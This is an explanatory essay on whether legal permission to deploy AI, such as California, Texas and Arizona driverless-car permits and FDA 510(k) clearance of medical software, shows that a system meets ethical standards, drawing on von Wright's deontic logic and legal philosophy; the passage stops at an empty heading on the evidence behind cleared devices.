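# Does legal permission to deploy show that an AI system meets ethical standards?

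## What counts as legal permission, and how can it differ from ethical approval?

A company has legal permission to deploy an artificial intelligence (AI) system when it may lawfully sell the system or put it to use. Sometimes the company first needs a permit, a term used here broadly to include licences, clearances and conformity marks. California issues permits for driverless cars, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical software, and the European Union (EU) requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to undergo a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product meets its rules. In many other cases, nobody has made a decision about the system, and the company may deploy it because no rule forbids it.

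A state permit for driverless taxis authorises a named company to run certain vehicles without a driver, in certain places and under certain conditions, because the company has met the state's requirements for doing so. A pedestrian in San Francisco who sees one of these taxis and knows that the state licensed it may read more into the permit, concluding that officials tested the car, found it safe for people on foot and were satisfied about the video its cameras take of her. She would have to read the requirements to find out whether they cover those things.

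### How much an outside body examines

The most useful way to rank forms of permission is by how much somebody outside the company looks at before the system reaches the public. From least to most:

1. No rule at all. A company can release a general-purpose chatbot in the United States without a federal licence.
2. Registration, where the company files some particulars with an authority. China requires firms whose recommendation algorithms can sway public opinion to file details of them with the internet regulator.
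3. Self-certification, a firm's own formal statement that its product meets the rules, with no outside examination before sale. Under the EU AI Act, the maker of software that ranks job applicants assesses its own product and signs the declaration.
4. Clearance against an existing product. Most AI software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans enters the US market through 510(k) clearance, the FDA's finding that a device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale.
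5. Full approval on evidence that this particular product is safe and effective. In 1995 the FDA approved PAPNET, which used neural networks to pick out possibly abnormal cells on cervical smears.

The ranking is rough because real permits mix the rungs, as when an official signs off an application that consists largely of the company's own statements. The ranking also leaves out what happens after sale. A firm that certifies itself under threat of audits and heavy fines may take more care than one whose application gets past a hurried examiner. In everyday speech, people tend to call everything from the third rung upwards "approved", although under a US regulation it is misleading for a firm to present a clearance as official approval.

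### Weak and strong permission

Permission on the bottom rung differs in kind from permission on the top one. Deontic logic, the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition, has a name for each. The distinction comes from the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, a founder of the field. He had earlier treated permission as only the absence of a prohibition, but by the time he wrote "The Analysis of Norms", a chapter of his 1963 book *Norm and Action*, he thought this was a serious error.

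His reason was that nobody can list all possible acts in advance. New skills and institutions bring new kinds of act. In von Wright's example, a man could not get drunk until people had learnt to distil alcohol. When a new kind of act appears, the lawgiver may want to consider whether to order, permit or prohibit it. Until then the lawgiver's norms do not cover the act, and that is the only reason it is not forbidden.

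Von Wright distinguished two kinds of permission. An act has weak permission when no norm of the authority forbids it. It has strong permission when no norm forbids it and the authority's norms also cover it, which roughly means that the authority has considered the act and decided to permit it. In symbols, let O mean "ought" and P mean "may", and let N be the (consistent) set of norms that an authority has issued, along with everything that follows from them. An act *a* has weak permission if O(not-*a*) is absent from N, and strong permission if P(*a*) is in N. Strong permission implies weak permission, but not the reverse. Logicians still use both notions, and *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2023) analyses them across a family of formal systems.

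A new AI product in a country with no AI rules is close to a textbook case of weak permission. The government allows it only in the sense that no rule forbids it. No official has judged the product, favourably or otherwise, so there is no official judgement for anyone to rely on.

Von Wright's account suggests that strong permission need not involve ethical approval. An authority can grant a strong permission without being aware of it, because the permission can follow logically from other norms. A legal order may even contain a general rule that permits whatever the order does not forbid. Von Wright called such an order closed, and its norms cover every act, including acts that no legislator has imagined. A new AI system would have strong permission there from the day of its invention, even if nobody had examined it. Whether anyone examined an AI system, and for what, is therefore more useful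 for judging it than whether its permission is strong.

Even strong permission does not require the authority to think well of the act. In its weakest form, toleration, the authority does not care whether the subject does the act and undertakes only not to interfere. If the authority also forbids other people to hinder the act, the subject has what von Wright called a right, and if it orders other people to make the act possible, the subject has a claim.

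### Why law and ethics can part

Legal positivism is the thesis that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what legislatures enact and judges decide, and not on whether the law is good. The English jurist John Austin gave the classic statement in 1832: "The existence of law is one thing; its merit and demerit another." On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains, "valid" has two senses. It can mean that a rule belongs to the legal system because it came from a recognised source, or that there is a sound moral justification for respecting the rule. Someone can know that the law of ancient Athens provided for ostracism without knowing whether ostracism was justified.

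Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal positivist, described legal validity as a chain. A corporation's by-law is valid because the legislature gave the corporation the power to make it, and the legislature gets its own powers from a constitution. A permit similarly depends on an agency's authority under a regulation, which in turn depends on a statute. Tracing this chain shows that the right office issued the permit in the right way, but not whether the product treats people decently, unless a law in the chain required the office to check. A legislature can write an ethical test into a statute, and the permit then reflects whatever the office found when it applied the test.

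No positivist holds that legal validity settles the moral question. H.L.A. Hart, a dominant figure in English-language legal philosophy, thought that people who read moral ideals into the law were more prone to defer to it excessively. He warned them against an "enormous overvaluation of the importance of the bare fact" that a rule is valid law.

The rival tradition, natural law, holds that moral content helps determine what counts as law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law*, people commonly attribute its slogan, that an unjust law is not law, to Cicero, Augustine and Aquinas. If an unjust permission is likewise not a true permission, official approval alone cannot establish even that a deployment is legal, because an observer must first decide whether the permission is just. Under either tradition, then, official approval does not by itself show that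 an AI system meets ethical standards.

Permission and ethical approval can also differ where rights are involved. In 1981 the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that a person can have a moral right to do something morally wrong. *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses* (Wright, 2009) collects his examples, which include a lottery winner who gives nothing to charity, a campaign worker who manipulates simple-minded voters and a man who is rude in a railway carriage. People say that such acts are wrong but that the person has a right to do them, which sounds like a contradiction.

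Waldron answered that rights protect ranges of choice, not single acts. We defend freedom of expression, for example, because choosing what to say and whom to join matters to a person's integrity and self-definition. Any range broad enough to matter in that way will contain some wrong choices. As Muñoz puts it in *The Right to Do Wrong*, a review of the legal scholar Mark Osiel's 2019 book of that name, if we cut them all out, the right protects only bland choices, such as chocolate or vanilla ice cream. Herstein, in *Defending the right to do wrong*, describes the right as a right against interference by others. It limits what other people may do to the wrongdoer but does not make the act any less wrong.

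Wright thinks Waldron never explains why we should not test directly whether each act serves autonomy. If rights exist to serve autonomy, Wright asks, why protect a racist speech that does nothing for the speaker's autonomy? His own answer is that people who interfere are fallible and biased, so general rules work better than case-by-case interference. *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) goes further and denies that autonomy requires a right to do wrong, since the options morality permits already vary enough to give people significant choices.

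This dispute matters less for AI companies than it might seem, because the autonomy defence concerns persons shaping their own lives, and it is a stretch to say that a corporation defines itself morally by launching a product. But the distinction that everyone in the debate assumes, between "nobody may stop you" and "you are acting well", still applies to companies. Muñoz gives the example of someone who is told to get a flu shot and replies that they may do as they like with their own body. The reply may be true, but it doesn't settle whether they should get the shot.

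Osiel's reasons for the gap fit companies better than Waldron's do. According to Muñoz's account of Osiel, law and common morality differ most when people do not trust officials to enforce morals, when they do not know that a legal right to do wrong exists, or when enforcement would cost too much or could not produce the motives that morality requires. American law lets people disinherit their children on a whim and shed their debts through bankruptcy, and it relies on stigma to discourage abuses. If the arrangement works this way, treating "it's legal" as settling a moral argument undermines it, because the law could be this permissive only on the assumption that people would keep criticising abuses.

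A simpler account of the gap, given in a Salem Press reference entry, is that law sets the minimum standards of behaviour that society requires and ethics goes beyond them. Officials have to be able to enforce those standards, which favours what they can measure and prove. Enough legislators also have to agree on them. According to *public choice* theory, even reaching agreement is largely a contest between interest groups. Drug companies, for instance, seek or oppose regulations depending on how the rules affect their profits. Bilz and Nadler (2008) describe this theory in *Law, Psychology & Morality*, then argue against the wider scepticism about law that it belongs to.

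The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written in 2019 by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel advising the European Commission, treats being lawful, ethical and robust as separate components of trustworthy AI. The guidelines go beyond lawfulness because laws can lag behind technology, fall out of step with ethical norms or be poorly suited to some problems. AI Standards Hub's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* summarizes each component as necessary but not sufficient.

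A missing permit does not prove an ethical failing. Some legal requirements, such as filing the right form by the right date, have little ethical content, so a harmless, useful system can lack a permit because its maker got the paperwork wrong.

### The case for reading something into a permit

Law and ethics are still connected. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart said that nobody could seriously dispute that conventional morality and enlightened moral criticism had profoundly influenced the development of law everywhere. Legal scholars Bilz and Nadler argue that law is a very important way for a democratic society to express and enforce its moral codes. They point to research in which people largely agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness, and hold that most laws broadly reflect such shared judgements. A statute that keeps unsafe medical devices off the market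 is also a public moral judgement, which elected representatives made and can revise. It arguably has a better claim to represent the public's views than any list of principles that a company or a philosopher draws up.

The other strong point in favour of permits is the information behind them. A company that wants full approval has to hand over trial data, design documents and records of failure that it might never publish. Officials can question the company further and compare its answers with its competitors' files. A member of the public who distrusts the product has usually seen none of this, so it would be odd for her to give the regulator's decision no weight.

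Both points are sound within limits that depend on the permit. Bilz and Nadler cite agreement about the seriousness of crimes and civil violations, but they acknowledge that people disagree widely about the morality of other matters, such as abortion and the death penalty. If the public has no shared judgement about some use of AI, a statute cannot embody one. Even when a statute does embody a moral judgement, that judgement affects a particular product only through the criteria officials apply to it. If Parliament or Congress cares about fairness but the application form has no question about it, the permit gives no information about whether the product is fair. The informational argument is strong for full approval and weaker for self-certification, where officials have seen nothing before sale. It does not apply where there is no rule at all.

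### Eight standards for comparing permits

Whether legal permission shows that a system meets ethical standards depends largely on what the permit covers, so a comparison needs a fixed list of things a permit might cover. These eight standards are a workable list.

| Standard | Question |
|---|---|
| User safety | Does the system avoid unacceptable risks to the people who use it? |
| Bystander safety | Does it avoid such risks to people who never chose to use it? |
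| Real benefit | Does it do the job that people get it for, in ordinary conditions? |
| Fairness across groups | Does it serve people of different sex, race, age or disability about equally well? |
| Privacy | Does the company limit and protect the personal data that it takes? |
| Consent and notice | Do people know that the system is acting on them, and can they refuse where refusal matters? |
| Honest marketing | Can the company back up what it tells buyers and the public? |
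| Accountability with redress | Can someone whom the system harms find out who is responsible and get a remedy? |

Others could draw up the list differently. ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines* notes that the European Commission's advisers settled on seven key requirements after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments. These include human oversight and environmental well-being, which have no row of their own in the table. The table separates users from bystanders because a regulator can look closely at one group and hardly at all at the other. There is also a fair case for including the working conditions of the people who label training data. A longer list would tend to make any permit look narrower, so counting the empty boxes does not give a meaningful score.

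Under a permit, each ethical standard is *checked* if an outside body examines it, *declared* if the firm vouches for it, and *not covered* if the permit does not address it. Suppose an app assesses photographs of moles for signs of skin cancer. The agency reads the app's accuracy study, so accuracy, which is one part of real benefit, is checked. The company signs a statement that it handles the photographs properly, so privacy is declared. Nobody raises the company's advertisements, so honest marketing is not covered.

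The label "checked" means that somebody looked, whether by running independent tests or only by reading the company's summary of its own. "Declared" is stronger evidence where a false declaration is a crime that prosecutors pursue. "Not covered" describes only the permit. General privacy and consumer-protection laws may still bind the maker of the mole app, though the permit is no evidence that the maker obeys them.

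Reading the statute, the application and the decision therefore shows what a permit certifies. It takes surveys and experiments to find out what people think it certifies, and whether the pedestrian in San Francisco is typical. Neither settles what a careful observer should infer from a permit. That depends on how many times more likely systems that meet a standard are to obtain the permit than systems that do not, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio. A permit that covers only safety could still be modest evidence about privacy, if companies that are careless with one tend to be careless with the other and fail to get the permit. Even if officials check a standard in detail, the permit could be nearly worthless as evidence that a system meets it if they pass almost every applicant.

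## What does a driverless car permit certify?

California's driverless car permit certifies that a company has tested its vehicles on public roads and has persuaded state officials, mostly with its own evidence, that the vehicles are not unreasonably dangerous. It certifies little about privacy and nothing about whether the cars serve different groups of people equally well. Texas and Arizona require much less, and a company can deploy driverless cars there based on its own written statements.

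California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced its current rules on 28 April 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) called them the most comprehensive in the country. A company has to go through three stages, each with its own permit: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means use outside a testing programme.

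### How a company gets the permit

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to first test its vehicles off public roads, in controlled conditions that resemble the intended ones as closely as practicable, and to reasonably conclude that they are safe to test on public roads. The company then applies for a permit to test with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel, watches the road and can take over immediately. It pays $3,600 for up to ten vehicles, shows that it could pay $5 million in damages, and vouches for each driver's training and record. It may give rides to the public but may not charge for them.

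After 50,000 miles of this, the company can apply to test with nobody at the wheel. Heavy-duty vehicles such as lorries need 500,000 miles, of which up to 400,000 may be outside California. The company reports its collisions, hard braking and system failures from the past year. It also writes a plan for police officers and firefighters that covers how to approach a driverless car, get passengers out, disconnect the power and tow the car away.

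To deploy without a driver, a company must test for another 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, this time with the driver's seat empty. It then applies under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* and pays a $3,275 fee. It sends the DMV its test mileage and a year of data on collisions, hard braking and "immobilisations", in which a car stops in a live traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. The DMV must give public notice of the application and wait 30 days before approving it.

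These distances are too short to show that a car will rarely kill anyone. Suppose serious crashes happen at random, at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So a clean record over *n* miles rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*. A light vehicle has to cover 100,000 miles over the two testing stages, and a clean record over that distance would still be compatible with one serious crash every 33,000 miles. Road crashes in the United States kill roughly one person for every 80 million miles driven. A safety driver was also there to prevent crashes for half of the required distance. The mileage rule can expose an immature system that crashes often, but officials have to rely on the company's engineering and reasoning to judge rarer dangers.

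### What officials review

The company sets out that reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. California now requires one at every stage. It must address 14 topics, including how the company tests for unforeseen dangerous situations, the delay on the link between a car and its remote staff, and what happens when passengers misuse the car. Some commenters objected that this went further than industry definitions of a safety case, such as the one in the standard UL 4600. The DMV rejected the objection, according to lawyers at Covington on the blog Inside Global Tech.

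The DMV reviews the safety case and may call in outside experts. The company must submit a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and describe the evidence for it. Officials may ask for more, but the rules do not require them to see the underlying test results or to test a car themselves. The company has to describe only the non-proprietary aspects of the system's design. It also supplies the collision, braking and immobilisation data, although the collision reports are copies of ones it has already had to send to the federal regulator.

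The DMV must approve the application if the company has submitted everything required and has tested enough to satisfy the department that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The Covington lawyers point out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", which leaves the DMV considerable discretion.

This test is the closest the permit comes to an ethical judgement. Every car poses some risk, so an official who applies the test has to decide how much danger to people on the street is acceptable in return for the service. The test covers more than passengers, so the pedestrian in San Francisco would be right to think that her safety counted. But the rules give no method for making the decision. They do not require officials to consider whether the car is safer than a human driver, or whether it protects its passengers at the expense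 of people on foot. They also do not require the DMV to publish its reasons for an approval, so an outsider may have no way of knowing whether officials considered these questions or how they answered them.

### What the company declares

On many other points the company simply certifies that something is true. Among other things, it certifies that its vehicles:

- meet the federal vehicle safety standards, or have an exemption;
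- cannot drive themselves outside the conditions for which the company designed them;
- will obey traffic law, except when departing from it makes people safer;
- meet current industry standards for resisting cyber-attacks;
- record sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision.

The company also certifies that it has tested the vehicles and, based on the results, "is satisfied" that they are safe for public roads in California. The state's earlier rules required the same certification, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018).

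Certifications like these have some value. The company knows its product better than any official does, and whoever completes a plan or report for the application has to sign it under penalty of perjury. The safety case also covers some of the declared points, such as cybersecurity, so officials see an argument for those points as well as a signature. But the statement that the company "is satisfied" describes only the company's opinion, and an overconfident company could sign it honestly about a dangerous car.

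### Privacy, fairness and benefit

The privacy rule says the company must either anonymise any personal information the car collects beyond what safe driving requires, or tell passengers in writing what that information is and how the company will use it. If the company sells or leases cars to the public and does not anonymise the information, it needs the owner's written approval to collect it, and it may not refuse the car to someone who withholds approval. The application must include a copy of the written disclosure.

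The rule does not limit how much a robotaxi company may collect about its passengers, as long as it tells them. It does even less for people outside the car, because "personal information" covers only information that someone could link to the vehicle's passengers, registered owner or lessee. A company that chooses to disclose therefore need not mention its video of the pedestrian in San Francisco. Other privacy laws may protect her, but the permit rules give her no way to refuse. The company must tell local authorities where and when its cars will run, and the DMV gives public notice, but neither step requires the consent of people who share the street with the cars.

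The application does not require separate safety results for different groups of people. A company need not show, for example, that its cars detect children as reliably as adults, or wheelchair users as reliably as people on foot. A careful company or official might see that such figures are included in the safety case, but an observer can't tell from the permit whether this happened.

The permit does not certify real benefit either, because the DMV does not check whether the service gets people where they want to go at a price and speed that make it worth having. Arguably it shouldn't, since customers can judge a taxi ride for themselves more easily than a medical scan. The deployment rules restrict when a company may advertise a car as autonomous, but officials do not review its marketing before they grant the permit.

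### Keeping and losing the permit

A testing permit lasts two years. A deployment permit has no end date, but it covers only the conditions that the company applied for. The company must apply again to use a new vehicle model, enter a new area or type of road, change its operating hours, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. It doesn't have to apply again for a new version of the driving software unless the update involves one of those changes, and it must promise to keep updating the software to improve safety. Within months, a permit may therefore cover cars running software that no official has reviewed.

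Supervision after approval partly makes up for this. The California DMV requires crash reports and quarterly reports of miles driven and immobilisations. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours. If something looks wrong, the DMV can demand video, sensor data and the software version. It can then restrict the fleet's size, operating area or hours, or require a person in the car.

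The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit, normally with 30 days' notice, if the company lets its insurance lapse, submits misleading information, ignores requests for information or creates an unreasonable risk. It can act at once if the cars pose an imminent hazard or, as with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023, if the company has misrepresented safety information. It can also immediately suspend cars whose driving system is under an open federal recall. Most of these grounds concern safety or honesty towards the department, but any breach of the deployment rules also counts, so a company that failed to give passengers the privacy disclosure could in principle lose its permit.

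A permit that is still in force is therefore somewhat better evidence than the original approval, because it suggests that the DMV has not since found a serious problem in the reports. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely officials read them.

### Fares and federal standards

To run a driverless taxi business, a company needs both a DMV permit and permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates private companies that carry paying passengers. The DMV decides whether the vehicle may drive itself on public roads, and the commission decides whether the company may charge the public for rides. The DMV left the commission's requirements unchanged in 2026, as Inside Global Tech notes. When the commission set up its deployment programmes in 2020, it required driverless companies to file a passenger safety plan and to report on things the DMV does not ask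 about, such as wheelchair-accessible rides and service in disadvantaged communities. These reports give officials some information about fairness, but the reporting requirement does not set a standard that companies must meet.

The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for the design and performance of vehicles, while the states regulate how vehicles operate on the road. The manufacturer certifies that a new car meets the federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve the car before sale. The agency can enforce the standards and act on defects afterwards.

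Those standards have had little to do with how a car drives itself. In 2019, federal accident investigators found that NHTSA had no required standards for automated driving systems and had proposed no test of their performance. According to the Covington lawyers, when California adopted its 2026 rules, NHTSA was still encouraging companies to submit voluntary safety self-assessments, which it neither approved nor commented on. On California's form, the company certifies that the driving system meets the federal standards for its model year, "if any". Compliance with federal standards is therefore evidence about such things as brakes and lights, but little evidence of whether the software will recognise a person crossing the road at night.

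The division between state and federal power is also unsettled. The Covington lawyers think federal law may override some of California's design requirements, such as the two-way voice link for emergency workers. They also report that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn or negate the new rules, and that the California Teamsters, a trade union body, have vowed legal action.

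### The death in Tempe

In 2015, Arizona's governor issued an order allowing companies to test and operate automated vehicles without applying to do so. In December 2016, the Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) advertised the state to Uber and other companies as a place with "no special permits or licensing required", in a news release that Voice Media Group later quoted. The governor's order gave strong permission in von Wright's terms, because the governor had considered automated driving and allowed it, but no official had assessed Uber's cars.

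On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only make a collision less severe. The company had also deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. That left the safety driver to prevent the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second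 before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and ADOT's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. The board criticised Arizona for having no safety-focused process for approving applications before the crash, and for doing nothing to create one in the 20 months after it. It recommended that the state require companies to submit a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive drivers, and have a group of experts evaluate the plan before granting a permit.

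Such a review might have saved the woman's life, since officials would have asked about the right things. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which removed a safeguard and increased the demands on the remaining driver. But a written plan might still have looked adequate. Uber had procedures for its drivers and the means to check whether they followed them, but it rarely checked, and that is hard to see from an application. The case for review before permission is that it gives officials a chance to catch such failures, which they did not have in Arizona.

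### What Arizona and Texas require now

Arizona has since put into statute much of a second order that the governor issued 17 days before the crash, according to ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. Under Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, anyone who wants to run a car with no human driver must submit a plan for how police should interact with the vehicle and a written statement acknowledging that the car complies with federal law where required, can obey state traffic law, will reach a safe stopped state if its driving system fails, and meets the state's registration and insurance rules. The section does not require an official to approve either document, nor does it require the expert evaluation that the NTSB recommended.

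If the documents are missing, ADOT can order the company to stop until it submits them. The state can also suspend a vehicle's registration or restrict its operation later if evidence shows that it is mechanically unsafe and endangers people, according to Justia's *2025 Arizona Revised Statutes* (2025).

Texas's procedure looks more like a permit. Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to carry people or goods commercially without a human driver, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). To get it, the company or the manufacturer acknowledges in writing six points similar to Arizona's, including that each vehicle has a recording device. The company also certifies that the state police have its plan for emergency workers. Under Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*,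 TxDMV "shall approve" the application once it has verified that these requirements are met. The statute does not require a minimum number of test miles or a safety case. The authorisation is free and does not expire, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

A Texan can look up a robotaxi company on the state's website and see whether it has an active authorisation. An active authorisation shows that the company made the required statements and that the state has not withdrawn its permission, but it does not show that anyone tested the statements about safety.

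Texas relies more on enforcement after authorisation. Police can cite the company for traffic offences, and members of the public can send safety complaints to TxDMV. But the department can act against an authorisation on safety grounds only if a vehicle is in unsafe condition and its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. Even then, it must first give the company time to correct the problem. This approach has some advantages, since paperwork before launch may delay a technology that could make roads safer, and real driving reveals things that applications do not. But a new authorisation is weak evidence of safety, because the state has yet to see how the company's cars perform under it.

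The table below compares the three states' requirements with the eight standards. The California column covers only the DMV's deployment permit for driverless vehicles. In that column, "checked" means officials review evidence the company supplies.

| Standard | California | Texas | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| User safety | Checked | Declared | Declared |
| Bystander safety | Checked | Declared | Declared |
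| Real benefit | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Fairness across groups | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Privacy | Declared for passengers and owners; not covered for bystanders | Not covered | Not covered |
| Consent and notice | Declared for passengers and owners, on data only; bystanders cannot refuse | Not covered | Not covered |
| Honest marketing | Not covered, apart from the limit on advertising a car as autonomous | Not covered | Not covered |
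| Accountability with redress | Checked for ability to pay damages; declared for crash recording | Declared for insurance and crash recording | Declared for insurance and liability to traffic citations |

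## What does FDA clearance of medical AI certify?

Most medical AI reaches American hospitals through 510(k) clearance, which certifies that a new product is about as safe and effective as an older one for the same purpose. Clearance does not certify that patients do better when their doctors use the product, and few companies have published evidence of such a benefit.

Like California's DMV, the FDA works mainly from evidence that the company supplies. But DMV officials decide for themselves what counts as an unreasonable risk, while an FDA official reviewing a 510(k) application compares the new product with a particular older one. This comparison makes the FDA's decision more predictable, but an observer can learn little from a clearance if nobody knows how well the older product works.

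The FDA had authorised about 1,600 AI devices by September 2026 (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Roughly three-quarters are for radiology. The legal term "device" includes software that runs on an ordinary hospital computer.

### Three routes to the market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, from bandages in class I to pacemakers in class III. Most AI products are in class II. A device's route to market depends on its class and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

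High-risk devices normally need premarket approval. The company has to provide scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective. A company with a new kind of device that poses a low or moderate risk can instead use the De Novo route, which also requires it to show that the device itself is safe and effective, though often with less evidence. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category for the device and sets "special controls", which are requirements that later products in the category must meet. The makers of those later products can then use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their product is equivalent to the first one.

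In *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues reviewed 1,016 AI devices and found that 96.5% had come through the 510(k) route, about 3% through De Novo and under 1% through premarket approval.

### How substantial equivalence works

The company starts by naming a predicate, the older product it wants the FDA to compare with the new one. Officials then check whether the new product has the same intended use. If it does, and its technology is also the same, it is substantially equivalent. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the company's data must show that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate.

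In August 2018 the FDA cleared Aidoc's BriefCase. It analyses CT scans of the head for signs of bleeding and alerts the radiologist, who can then read the suspicious scans first. Its predicate was Viz.ai's ContaCT, which the FDA had authorized through the De Novo route six months earlier. ContaCT analyses a different type of CT scan for a blocked artery in the brain and alerts a stroke specialist.

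Although a bleed and a blockage are very different emergencies, and a drug that dissolves a clot can kill a patient who is bleeding, the two products had the same intended use because the FDA defined it broadly. Each was meant to draw attention to scans with a suspected time-critical finding while doctors went on reading every scan as usual. Both products relied on image-analysis algorithms. The change of disease and scan did not raise a new kind of question, since officials would want to know how many true cases either product caught, how often it raised false alarms and how quickly it sent the alert.

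Aidoc submitted results from a test on about 200 stored scans. BriefCase flagged about 94% of the scans that showed bleeding and left about 92% of the others unflagged. Viz.ai's figures for blocked arteries, from 300 stored scans, had been about 88% and 90%. Officials therefore had evidence that BriefCase worked as an alarm, and they could compare it with the predicate. Neither company had to show that patients survived more often or recovered better because of the alerts.

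Once the FDA has cleared a product, another company can use it as a predicate, and small losses of quality could accumulate over a long chain of such comparisons. If software catches 94% of about 100 positive scans in a test, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 87% to 98%. The next product could therefore be several percentage points worse without a similar test revealing it, and the one after that could be worse again. Special controls limit this drift by requiring makers of triage software such as BriefCase to submit their own performance tests. But a predicate need not use AI at all, and Loganathan and colleagues cite research in which as many as a third did not. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that current rules also allow a company to use a predicate that its maker has voluntarily recalled.

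Companies also change their software after clearance. They need a new clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but the company is the first to judge whether it could. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* identified 69 AI products for detecting, diagnosing or triaging disease as of June 2022, eight of which had been resubmitted to the FDA with improvements under the same name. A company can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, and then make those changes without applying again. These rules are stricter than California's rules for driving software, though an observer may still need to check which version the FDA reviewed.

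### Clearance is not approval

Under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.97, a finding of substantial equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval of the device" (FindLaw, *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*). A company that uses its compliance with the 510(k) rules to create an impression of official approval is misbranding its product, which is illegal.

The same applies to a company that implies that its FDA registration number means approval, according to the FDA's *Labeling Requirements*. Companies with premarket approval, however, may say that the FDA approved their device. The law barred them from mentioning the approval in labels or advertisements until Congress repealed that restriction in 1997.

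The regulation fits the logic of the 510(k) route. An official who finds two products equivalent has not judged that either is good. If the predicate is mediocre, an equally mediocre new device should pass, as long as it meets any special controls. But even specialists find it hard to keep clearance and approval distinct. Papers by Mesko and by Windecker and colleagues both have "FDA-Approved" in their titles, although about 97% of the devices that Windecker and colleagues studied had been cleared, not approved. The misbranding rule restricts only the companies selling the devices, so anyone else can call them approved.

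### Software that needs no review

Some medical software needs no clearance because it is not legally a device. Congress created this exclusion in 2016 for certain software that supports doctors' and nurses' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance now in force, explains the four conditions. To qualify, software must:

- not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces;
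- display, analyse or print medical information;
- support a health professional's decision or recommend something to them;
- let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

According to CITI Program, typical examples are alerts about harmful drug interactions, tools that match a patient's records to clinical guidelines, and ranked lists of treatment options. BriefCase cannot qualify because it analyses scans. An app that advises patients directly cannot qualify either, although other FDA policies may exempt it.

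In January 2026 the FDA also relaxed its approach to software that gives a doctor one recommendation instead of a list. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This permission leaves the legal requirements in place. The company relies on the agency's stated intention not to enforce them, which is close to what von Wright called toleration.

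The FDA loosened its policy on wellness products at the same time. Some wearables that estimate bodily measurements without piercing the skin now count as general wellness products, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* notes that their makers have to validate the outputs and avoid suggesting that the product diagnoses disease or replaces an authorised device. The agency made both changes without public input, according to *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

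Which devices the FDA reviews may well change again. In August 2026 the agency asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (Yesil Science, 2026) describes a federal pilot that lets some of these devices reach patients before their makers have to prove they are safe. A patient whose hospital uses medical AI therefore can't assume that the FDA has reviewed it.

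### The evidence behind cleared devices

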